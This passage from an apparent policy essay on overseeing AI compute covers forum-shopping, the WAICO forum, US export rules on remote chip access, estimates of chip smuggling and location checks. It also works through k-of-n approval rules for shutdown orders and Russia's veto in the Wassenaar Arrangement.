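Moving a data centre is much harder than changing a bank charter. The new site needs land, a large power supply and thousands of chips, and few places can provide all of them quickly. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* discusses two constraints on technology companies that apply here. Companies need public acceptance, and they must take a country's laws and resources as a bundle, so a developer that wants lenient AI rules must also accept that country's taxes, courts and electricity grid.

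But a developer chooses a jurisdiction each time it builds a new site, and one that rents chips can choose again with each contract. Sometimes a developer can switch jurisdictions without moving anything physical. The same essay cites Facebook, which changed its terms and conditions to reduce the exposure of users' data to strict European privacy laws. Similarly, a developer could use a foreign subsidiary for a training run without moving its engineers.

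Countries that want data centres may compete by offering lighter oversight. Suppose two states want the same data centre, which would bring its host $100 million. The developer prefers a lax state, and chooses at random if both have the same rules. Lax oversight of the site would cause $60 million of expected harm worldwide, and each of the two states would bear a tenth of it. The table gives the first state's expected gain or loss.

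| | Second state is strict | Second state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **First state is strict** | $50 million | −$6 million |
| **First state is lax** | $94 million | $44 million |

Each state gains by being lax, whatever the other does. As a result, each ends up with $44 million instead of the $50 million it could have expected under strict rules, while other countries bear $48 million of harm.

Actual competition may be milder, because inspection is a small expense next to chips and power, and a host may want strict rules for its own security. Braithwaite and Drahos (1999), in *Governance and Health*, drew on a large study of business regulation around the world and found that races to the top were common, as were races to the bottom. Access to a large market can produce a race to the top. A developer that wants to sell a model in Europe must satisfy the European Commission wherever it trains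 the model, so a lenient host saves it less. A developer that uses its model only internally, or sells it only outside Europe, does not face that pressure.

### Private regulators chosen by developers

Some proposals would let developers choose their overseer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a government commission should license several private regulators, each with its own technical standards and methods. A developer could choose one, which would audit it once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, except where the developer itself had been reckless or deceitful.

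Ball's plan concerns developers and their software, but a private regulator of this kind could also check how a developer uses its chips. Competition should make the regulators faster and cheaper, and encourage them to try new methods, such as using AI to monitor compliance. Ball recognises that competition also gives them a reason to be lenient, so under his plan the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator it found negligent. Every developer which that regulator had certified would then lose its legal protection, so a careful company would have reason to avoid a regulator that also certified careless ones.

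Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is and how much the developer would lose. Suppose a lax regulator saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $500 million. Choosing the lax regulator loses money on average only if the chance of revocation is above 4 per cent a year. A developer that could quickly get a new certificate elsewhere would lose less, so the chance would have to be higher to deter it.

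The commission might also hesitate to use such a blunt penalty. If one private regulator certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would punish all three for the failings of one, and each would lobby against it. Ball intends the bluntness to confine revocation to serious misconduct, but smaller failures might then go unpunished. He proposes limits on regulators' financial ties to the industry and on the share of staff who come from it. These would not remove the problem the Gujarat trial exposed, because a private regulator that wanted more business would still have reason not to upset the developers that chose it.

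### A rival forum in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement a year later, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai and commits it to making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

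Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, interpreted the proposal for WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. They compared its planned design with 14 other bodies, agreements and laws. Several Western-led groups admit only countries that share certain values, while the UN's bodies are open to all but tie AI to human rights. WAICO would admit any sovereign state regardless of its values and prioritize development.

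Guey and colleagues also scored each institution by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU AI Act −2. The score exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it treats safety as the opposite of development when an organisation can pursue both. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, acknowledged that before the signing WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had said who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

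WAICO is a clear case of states creating a new forum, but its members are not necessarily escaping a stricter one. Many of them had little say in the Western-led groups, and joining WAICO does not require them to leave the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

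WAICO currently fails the test of recognition for compute oversight. A data centre in Kazakhstan that uses American chips remains subject to American export rules whatever WAICO decides, and a developer that sells in Europe still answers to the Commission. This could change if Chinese companies supplied WAICO's members with enough advanced chips. Members could then agree on weaker rules for those chips, and Washington would have far less power to stop them.

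### Making it harder to shop

Governments can tie rules to something a company cannot easily leave behind, such as its chips or its parent company. American export rules follow the chip, so a developer cannot escape them by installing it in a lenient country. Since October 2023, the controls on advanced chips have also covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid them just by registering a company in Singapore. Smuggling and remote access weaken both methods.

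These rules also give more power to the US Commerce Department, which writes them. They limit forum-shopping partly by making oversight less polycentric, which leaves it more vulnerable if the department is captured.

Minimum standards are an alternative that leaves several overseers in place. Each overseer could add its own requirements, but none could attract companies by dropping below the minimum. For AI compute, the standards might require every host country to inspect large clusters and record who rents them. TRIPS shows that such standards can bind many countries if they come with something those countries want. It also shows that powerful states may write the standards to suit their own companies.

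Common standards are not enough if overseers apply them differently. The federal and state bank examiners used the same rating scale but still gave different ratings. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners had the most discretion. Standards for AI compute would therefore be safer if they relied on things a second inspector could measure again, such as the number of chips at a site.

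Another remedy is to assign overseers instead of letting companies choose them. Rotation does this, but the banking study suggests that overseers are less strict when they take turns than when they examine together. Before the rotation began, federal examiners generally visited state-chartered banks every year. Afterwards, compared with similar banks outside the programme, these banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign of more lenient supervision. For the largest AI clusters, it may be worth paying two overseers to inspect at the same time and, if they disagree, letting the stricter finding stand until they resolve it.

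If companies can still choose their overseer, regulators can at least stop them from switching during an investigation. After the financial crisis, Congress generally barred banks from changing charters while under a formal enforcement order or a written agreement about a significant problem, as the *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* explains. A bank might still avoid an order by switching before its regulator issues one. A rule for AI developers could apply as soon as an overseer opens an investigation, and require the next overseer to finish it. Overseers would also have less reason to be lenient if their budgets did not depend on how many companies chose them.

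Assigning companies to overseers, or stopping them from switching, requires an authority that both companies and overseers must obey. Congress can bind American regulators, and the European Union can bind its members, but neither can stop other countries from setting up their own forum. They can only make that forum less useful by refusing to recognise its decisions or by withholding chips and market access.

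## What falls between the authorities?

Forum-shopping requires a company or government that wants weaker oversight, but a gap can open even when every company obeys the law and every overseer does its job. Sometimes the overseers have powers over different things, and none covers the activity that matters. In other cases one body has the information and another has the power to act on it, or several bodies could act and each waits for the others.

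### Shipping, owning, renting and training

Four kinds of rule can apply to the same cluster of chips. Export law applies when the chips cross a border. Ownership rules depend on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. Rules for cloud companies concern the customers who rent the chips, and laws such as the EU AI Act concern the model that a customer trains on them. An arrangement that one kind of rule forbids may be legal under the other three.

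American controls on Chinese companies had a gap of this sort for years. The controls on advanced chips also cover the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, and under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials refuse such companies a licence by default. But the same companies could rent the same chips, because the Commerce Department did not regard remote use as an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the controls therefore did not stop foreign data centres from serving customers in countries where the chips could not be sent without a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for such customers.

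A second gap arose after the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing, moved the headquarters requirement from one regulation to another (Hogan Lovells, 2026). Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left exporters unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed a year later that it did. By then, Quartz (2026) reported, there were questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The bureau let data centres keep using any chips they had received this way until further notice.

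Both gaps arose inside a single agency. One authority can create gaps by reading its own powers narrowly or drafting its rules carelessly, though critics of divided oversight often blame gaps on having too many authorities. A second authority with power over renting might have closed the first gap sooner.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the bureau brought much of this renting under export law through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to keep Chinese and certain other foreign companies from using American chips abroad to train advanced models.

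Under the main provision, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will judge each application on its merits.

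Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need just over a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unified whole, so the size of a single building does not determine whether a licence is necessary.

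The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Its owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face "future export restrictions". This threat matters much less to a company that has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to buy more.

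A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also warns that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or making chips harder for them to get.

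The rules have two main exemptions. The control on data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media companies show each user. The bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security, but the exemption depends on what the chips are computing, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the transaction. An American owner of chips in Malaysia apparently still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

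The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere, by narrowing the ways a foundry can show that a design is not a controlled data-centre chip. But it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including an export classification, never enforced, for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the United States. The House's remote-access bill would let the bureau regulate such renting directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule is narrower and attaches conditions to the chip.

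### One cluster, before and after

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 2,000 H100s. Nvidia designed them, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a Singaporean company owns them and rents them all to an AI developer headquartered in Beijing. Nobody hides anything. The cluster scores 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the new threshold, and could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months.

| Body | What it has power over | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
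|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Exports and foreign transfers of the chips | Required no licence in practice | Requires a licence because of the destination, and another because of the tenant |
| Taiwan | Chips leaving Taiwan | Had no Chinese buyer to object to | No change |
| Malaysia | The site, its power supply and any chips leaving the country | Could regulate the site, but the chips stayed where they were | The same powers, with a risk of American penalties if it tolerates evasion |
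| Singapore | The company that owns the chips | Could question the owner, though the chips might never enter Singapore | The same powers |
| China | The tenant | Had little reason to object | No change |
| European Commission | Models supplied in Europe | Had no role unless the tenant offered its model there | No change |
| The owner | The rental contract | Knew the tenant and could rent to it freely under American law | Needs American permission |

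Before November, seven bodies had some control over this cluster, but none had both the power and a reason to stop the arrangement. The Commerce Department came closest. On paper, the Diffusion Rule required a licence for Malaysia, but the department had said it would not enforce the rule. It could have blocked the Beijing developer from buying the chips, but the developer was only renting them.

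Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule also makes disputable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so the department and the industry may disagree about how large the old gap was.

The new rule closes most of the gap, though renting is still easier than buying. The bureau applies a presumption of refusal if the developer wants to own the chips, and decides case by case if the developer wants to rent them. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including those under American arms embargoes. In other foreign countries, only the tenant's identity would trigger a licence requirement. None of the bodies in the table has to ask what the developer is training, unless the developer brings the finished model to Europe.

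The rule binds companies in Malaysia and Singapore, though neither country wrote it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), Singapore was still reviewing it the day after its release. Washington closed the gap by extending its own authority rather than agreeing with the host countries on who should check tenants. That was quicker, but the system now depends even more on one department's willingness to enforce the rule fairly.

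### How many chips go missing?

Unlike the owner in the example, who was open about everything, smugglers hide what they do, and a licence is of little use if the chips end up somewhere other than the address on the form. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, about why diversion is hard to detect. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, beyond the easy reach of American police. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each company knows about its own sale, and the bureau has to piece together the rest from tips, trade data, intelligence and occasional checks abroad.

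Estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, used press reports and sellers' advertisements to build a statistical model of smuggling to China in 2024. CNAS (2025) estimated that anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips could have been smuggled, and called some of the underlying data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases in indictments and investigative journalism, then modelled how much had escaped notice. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which compares customs records, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

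| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Statistical model | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | Count of documented cases | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | Statistical model | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence), with a median of 660,000 |
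| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | Comparison of two countries' customs records | $3.2 billion of servers that Malaysia did not record |

The results are hard to compare because some count chips and others convert them into H100s, and one newer chip may equal several H100s. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. The documented cases imply a total of about 600,000 H100-equivalents if investigators and journalists have found half of it, and about 3 million if they have found a tenth. The higher total is well above Epoch AI's range, and Epoch AI's median estimate implies that they have found a little under half.

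The documented cases alone equal about a quarter of the compute that China acquired legally or made itself. The median estimate would be about a third of all the compute China has, but at most about 4 per cent of the world's total, so most chips seem to go where the law allows.

The customs figures show how information can fall between two authorities. Each country's records look unremarkable alone, and the discrepancy appears only when someone compares them. The comparison does not prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions smugglers who moved over 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,000 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 chips. By this rough measure, Malaysia would be an important route but would not account for most of Epoch AI's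 median estimate.

### What location checks can add

A regulator that could locate chips after their sale would not need to reconstruct every transaction. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some way to locate them. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed five methods: in-person inspection, inspection of chips mailed in by their owners, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation. They asked whether each method's results would be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and one kind of geolocation, which relies on timed signals, met all four criteria.

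In this kind of geolocation, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after six milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 900 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because ordinary network delays also slow replies.

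CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. In-person inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. This ranking is fairly convincing because it held across so many scenarios, but the simulations do not establish how many chips either method would catch in practice. Tavenner reports that the researchers also see serious limitations in timed signals and recommend using inspections to follow up suspicious results. They expect location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

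Location checks would help with smuggled chips but not with rented ones. The 2,000 chips in the Malaysian example would pass every check, before and after November, because they never moved. Regulators would need the owner's customer records to find out who rents them, and access to the tenant's work to find out what it is training. A location check also can't make anyone act on the result. An American official who learns that chips have left their registered site usually needs another government's cooperation to look for them.

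### Many small sites

Every method so far is easier to apply to a large cluster than to a small one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judged that governments could probably monitor one another's leading AI projects well as long as training required many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Training across distant sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results over connections much slower than those inside one building. If developers overcome this difficulty, several authorities will lose sight of the same project at once.

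If 10,000 H100s were spread evenly over 20 sites in ten countries, each site would have 500 chips and, with cooling, draw about 0.7 megawatts, roughly as much as 550 American homes. It would not stand out in a satellite image or an electricity company's accounts. Each host government would know of a modest data centre, and each landlord would know of a modest customer. Each site would score 7.9 million, below the November threshold, but the 20 sites together would score 158 million.

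The rule's provision on linked data centres would count the 20 sites together if they worked as one. But the bureau would first have to learn that they were linked, and the evidence would be spread across ten jurisdictions. The draft treaty that would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s would cover each site without anyone having to discover the link, but it would also require inspecting a very large number of harmless clusters.

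Smaller models make the same problem worse. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that these models are becoming more valuable for specific uses, even when they are not trained on the most advanced chips. A threshold set high enough to spare ordinary businesses will therefore miss some models that matter.

### When each body expects another to act

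Regulators may know about a gap and still leave it open. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons*, the legal scholar William Buzbee (2003) explained this by comparing regulation to the shared pasture that Garrett Hardin's herders overgraze, except that regulators put too little effort into their shared task. When a harm is spread over many places and many bodies could regulate it, none of them has much reason to do so. Politicians are unlikely to be blamed for leaving things as they are. They may also get little credit for acting, because other regulators, whom they cannot control, may make decisions that leave the new rule ineffective.

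His argument fits the Malaysian cluster. If Malaysia had refused the tenant, it would have lost investment, most of the benefit would have gone to other countries, and the tenant might have rented in Thailand. Singapore could regard the site as Malaysia's business. Both could reasonably expect Washington to deal with the problem, since it was mainly Washington's concern.

Game theorists study a simple version of this, called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of several regulators would gain $4 million if anyone investigated a suspicious cluster, and that any regulator that investigated would pay $1 million. A lone regulator would investigate, for a profit of $3 million. Now suppose there are two regulators who cannot coordinate, and each acts with the same probability. Each is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the other waits a quarter of the time, so the chance that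 neither acts is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 per cent. With five regulators, each waits about 71 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 18 per cent.

The example assumes that all the regulators have the same stake. If one stands to gain far more than the rest, it will probably act alone, as the Commerce Department did in November. But that action came four years after the first controls on advanced chips and mainly concerned customers in China and a few other countries. A harm that worried every government only a little could go unaddressed for longer.

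### Does overlap close the gaps?

Chatham House argues that people will find a way around any single point of control, and that the United States and its partners should use several layers of control. If the layers fail independently, each extra one greatly reduces the chance that they all fail, as with Elinor Ostrom's three fisheries.

The record on smuggling offers some support for this. Journalists as well as prosecutors uncovered the documented cases, and Epoch AI, which has no official powers, published the discrepancy in the customs figures. Epoch AI needed no permission to look for a problem because anyone could compare the two countries' figures. Observers like these are easy to add and seldom interfere with one another.

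But of the bodies with authority over the Malaysian cluster, Taiwan's was concerned with where the chips were going, Singapore's with the owner and Malaysia's with the site, so together they did not provide three chances to catch the same problem. Adding a fourth body with power over, say, the building's water supply would not have helped. Overlap closes a gap only if at least two bodies have authority over the same activity, here the renting, and can learn who the tenant is.

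The volunteer's dilemma suggests that additional bodies may help more with noticing a problem than with dealing with it, because each may wait for another to act. Governments could reduce the waiting by agreeing in advance who acts first. For example, a host country might have to identify the tenants of every cluster above 760 H100s and send their names to the government that licensed the chips. If the host country did not reply within 30 days, the licensing government could inspect the owner's records itself or hold back the next shipment. The licensing government could still catch what the host country had missed, but neither could assume that the other was already looking.

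## How many bodies should have to agree?

Rules that establish in advance who investigates a suspicious cluster still need to set how many bodies must consent before anyone shuts it down. Requiring many bodies to consent protects developers from abusive orders, but it also gives more bodies the power to block a justified one.

### Two errors under one rule

Under a k-of-n rule, a decision takes effect once k of n bodies approve it. If a treaty names five bodies and a shutdown needs three approvals, k is 3 and n is 5. The bodies can err by approving an abusive order, such as one to close a developer because its owner criticised a president. They can also err by blocking a justified order, such as one to close a cluster that is training a dangerous model.

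If k of n bodies must approve an order, n − k + 1 refusals block it, because only k − 1 bodies are then left to approve. For example, three refusals block an order when three of five bodies must approve, but one refusal is enough when all five must.

Suppose the five bodies err independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an abusive order and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified one. There are ten ways to pick three bodies out of five, so the chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances that four or all five err gives about 0.9 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for every value of k. Its last column adds a 5 per cent chance that one power has captured all five bodies.

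| Approvals needed (k) | Chance of approving an abusive order | Refusals that block an order | Chance of blocking a justified order | Chance of approving an abusive order, with common capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% | 44% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% | 5.0% |

If five independent bodies each approve 10 per cent of abusive orders and block 10 per cent of justified ones, requiring two, three or four approvals makes both errors less common than relying on a single body. Requiring all five to approve stops almost all abusive orders but blocks four in ten justified ones. Letting any one of the five approve an order blocks almost no justified orders but allows four in ten abusive ones.

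The best k depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose abusive and justified orders come up equally often. Lowering k from 3 to 2 then makes sense only if blocking a justified order does more than nine times as much harm as approving an abusive one. Lowering k to 1 makes sense only if blocking a justified order does more than 729 times as much harm. An order to stop a cluster from producing a catastrophic model might justify that, but an order about a late report would not.

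A k-of-n approval rule can be restated as a veto rule. If every body answers, requiring four of five to approve a training run is the same as letting any two stop it. If a body doesn't answer, its silence counts as a refusal under the approval rule and as consent under the veto rule.

### Duplication in government

The idea that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole comes partly from early computing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann tried to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 he proposed giving the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer. With five machines, this is a 3-of-5 rule.

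In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to public administration. He began with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a faulty rudder. Landau argued that government needs "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability", though many administrators regarded any overlap between agencies as waste (quoted in the blog post *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, Acquisition Talk, 2022). In other words, each extra agency adds about the same cost but divides the remaining risk of failure.

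Landau's argument works best when any one part can do the whole job. The website Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor, another scholar of redundancy in government. If a car has several independent braking circuits and any one of them can stop it, each extra circuit makes total brake failure much less likely.

But each circuit might also brake without the driver touching the pedal, so extra circuits make unwanted stops more likely. An engineer could prevent nearly all of these by making the car stop only if every circuit engages, but then one faulty circuit would disable the brakes. Engineers call the first arrangement parallel and the second series.

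Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A space agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. If any one of several offices can stop a launch, the first error becomes less likely and the second more likely.

People may notice an unjustified shutdown much more readily than a failure to carry out a justified one. A developer shut down without good reason will complain immediately, but if the overseers block a justified shutdown, the people at risk may not know that anyone proposed it. Overseers who respond mainly to complaints could therefore set k too high.

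### When the bodies fail together

The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on the bodies being independent. If they are independent, the chance that all five approve an abusive order is one in 100,000. A 5 per cent chance that a single power controls all five raises this to one in 20, and no choice of k can bring it lower. That power could also make them refuse a justified order against itself, so the chance of wrongly refusing such an order cannot fall below 5 per cent either.

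Common capture makes unanimity a much worse trade-off. Raising k from 3 to 5 lowers the chance of approving an abusive order only from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent, but raises the chance of blocking a justified one from 5.8 to 44 per cent. Adding bodies does not help much, since the chance of approving an abusive order is still 5.1 per cent with nine bodies and a majority rule. Halving the chance of common capture while keeping the original five bodies would cut it to 3.3 per cent. Governments might therefore do more good by spending money on separating the overseers' staff, funding and sources of information than by spending it on new overseers.

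Engineers have made the same mistake about independence. Downer describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that could fly fairly safely on one engine but lost power in all four over the Indian Ocean in 1982, when volcanic ash clogged them. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a reading of four failed engines as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up.

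If five regulators all use the same test for dangerous models, a flaw in that test could mislead all of them, as with the two guidance computers. Like the 747 pilots, their officials might also think a simultaneous failure so unlikely that they dismiss a warning that all five regulators have been compromised.

Downer also points out that a system with backups needs a mechanism to decide when a part has failed, and that this mechanism can fail too. Under a k-of-n rule, somebody has to count the approvals and somebody has to carry out the decision. If only the US Commerce Department can withdraw a licence, a vote by five bodies has no effect unless the department acts on it.

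### When more people check less

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*: the guards may fail together, each may do less because others are on duty, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

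Shirking is a particular danger when several bodies must approve an order. Each may sign without much thought because it expects the others to check. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and he suspects the large number was part of the problem.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If only one guard needs to be effective, two guards succeed 84 per cent of the time, five succeed only 56 per cent, and six never succeed.

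Bunn objects that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, five guards succeed about 92 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent reduction, they succeed 99 per cent of the time. No public data showed which figure was right. Sagan's model therefore shows that extra guards can backfire, but not that they usually do.

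Shirking would have to be severe to cancel the protection that unanimity gives against abusive orders. Five bodies would each have to approve about 63 per cent of abusive orders before the group did as badly as one careful body that approves 10 per cent. This seems unlikely if each body has its own investigators, but much more likely if one body prepares the file and the other four read only its summary.

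Bunn recommends staging mock break-ins at a site to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Governments could test overseers similarly. An independent team could occasionally submit a fabricated shutdown order based on weak evidence, count the approvals, and cancel the order before it took effect. It could also submit well-founded orders. The results would replace the assumed 10 per cent with a measured figure and show whether the bodies tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

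### Vetoes held by rivals

So far the five bodies have refused justified orders only by mistake or because of capture. Governments also deliberately refuse measures that would hurt them. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must consent to a change. How much veto players can agree on depends more on how far apart their aims are than on how many players there are.

Suppose a treaty requires countries to register clusters of more than 1,000 chips, and each government will accept a new threshold only if it is closer than the current one to the threshold that government prefers. One government prefers 200 and another 600. They could agree on any threshold between 200 and 1,000. If a third joins that prefers 900, only thresholds between 800 and 1,000 remain possible. A fourth that prefers 700 changes nothing, because it would accept anything the third accepts. But a fifth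 that prefers 1,500 would accept only a threshold above 1,000, so no change would be possible.

Veto players can also bargain. A government that does not care about the threshold might still refuse to change it until the others lift an unrelated tariff. A veto is therefore valuable even to a holder that the measure would not harm, and the simple arithmetic of errors does not account for this.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

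The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest existing example of unanimous control over advanced technology. Its members agree on a list of arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) whose export each member should control. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, it dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia and India but not China.

Every member must consent to each addition to the list. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (CSIS) reports that adding a technology can take up to three years. If each of the 42 members independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, a proposal would pass only about 1 per cent of the time. The list grew anyway, which suggests that the members' interests were close enough for most of them to agree.

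That changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia began using its veto to block updates to the list, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* names quantum technology, advanced semiconductor tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as the main areas where members could not agree. Of these, semiconductor tools matter most for AI compute.

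The deadlock was partial. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and arms control, found that Wassenaar and two similar groups that include Russia struggled to adopt new categories and appoint chairs, but continued to make small updates to their lists. Russia did not cause every delay. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) notes that, because of the pandemic, the 2022 plenary was the first since 2019.

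The other members could not remove Russia. According to CSIS, the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision to do so would need Russia's own vote. Admitting a new member also requires consensus. In a document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), the Montenegrin government accused Russia of keeping Montenegro out although the country had met all the conditions.

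### How members acted without Russia

The consensus rule covers only the common list, so each member remains free to restrict its own exports. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and others adopted or tightened national controls on such technologies. That September the United States let companies export certain controlled technologies to countries with equivalent controls without an individual licence. CSIS counted 11 eligible countries and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all 24. The exemption gave governments a reason to adopt similar rules without giving any of them a veto.

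The European Union took longer. In May 2024 its ministers called for work on a law to adopt controls that Russia had blocked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added a set of these technologies to the EU's own control list, including chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the Financial Times, calls this the first time since the invasion that the Commission acted without international consensus.

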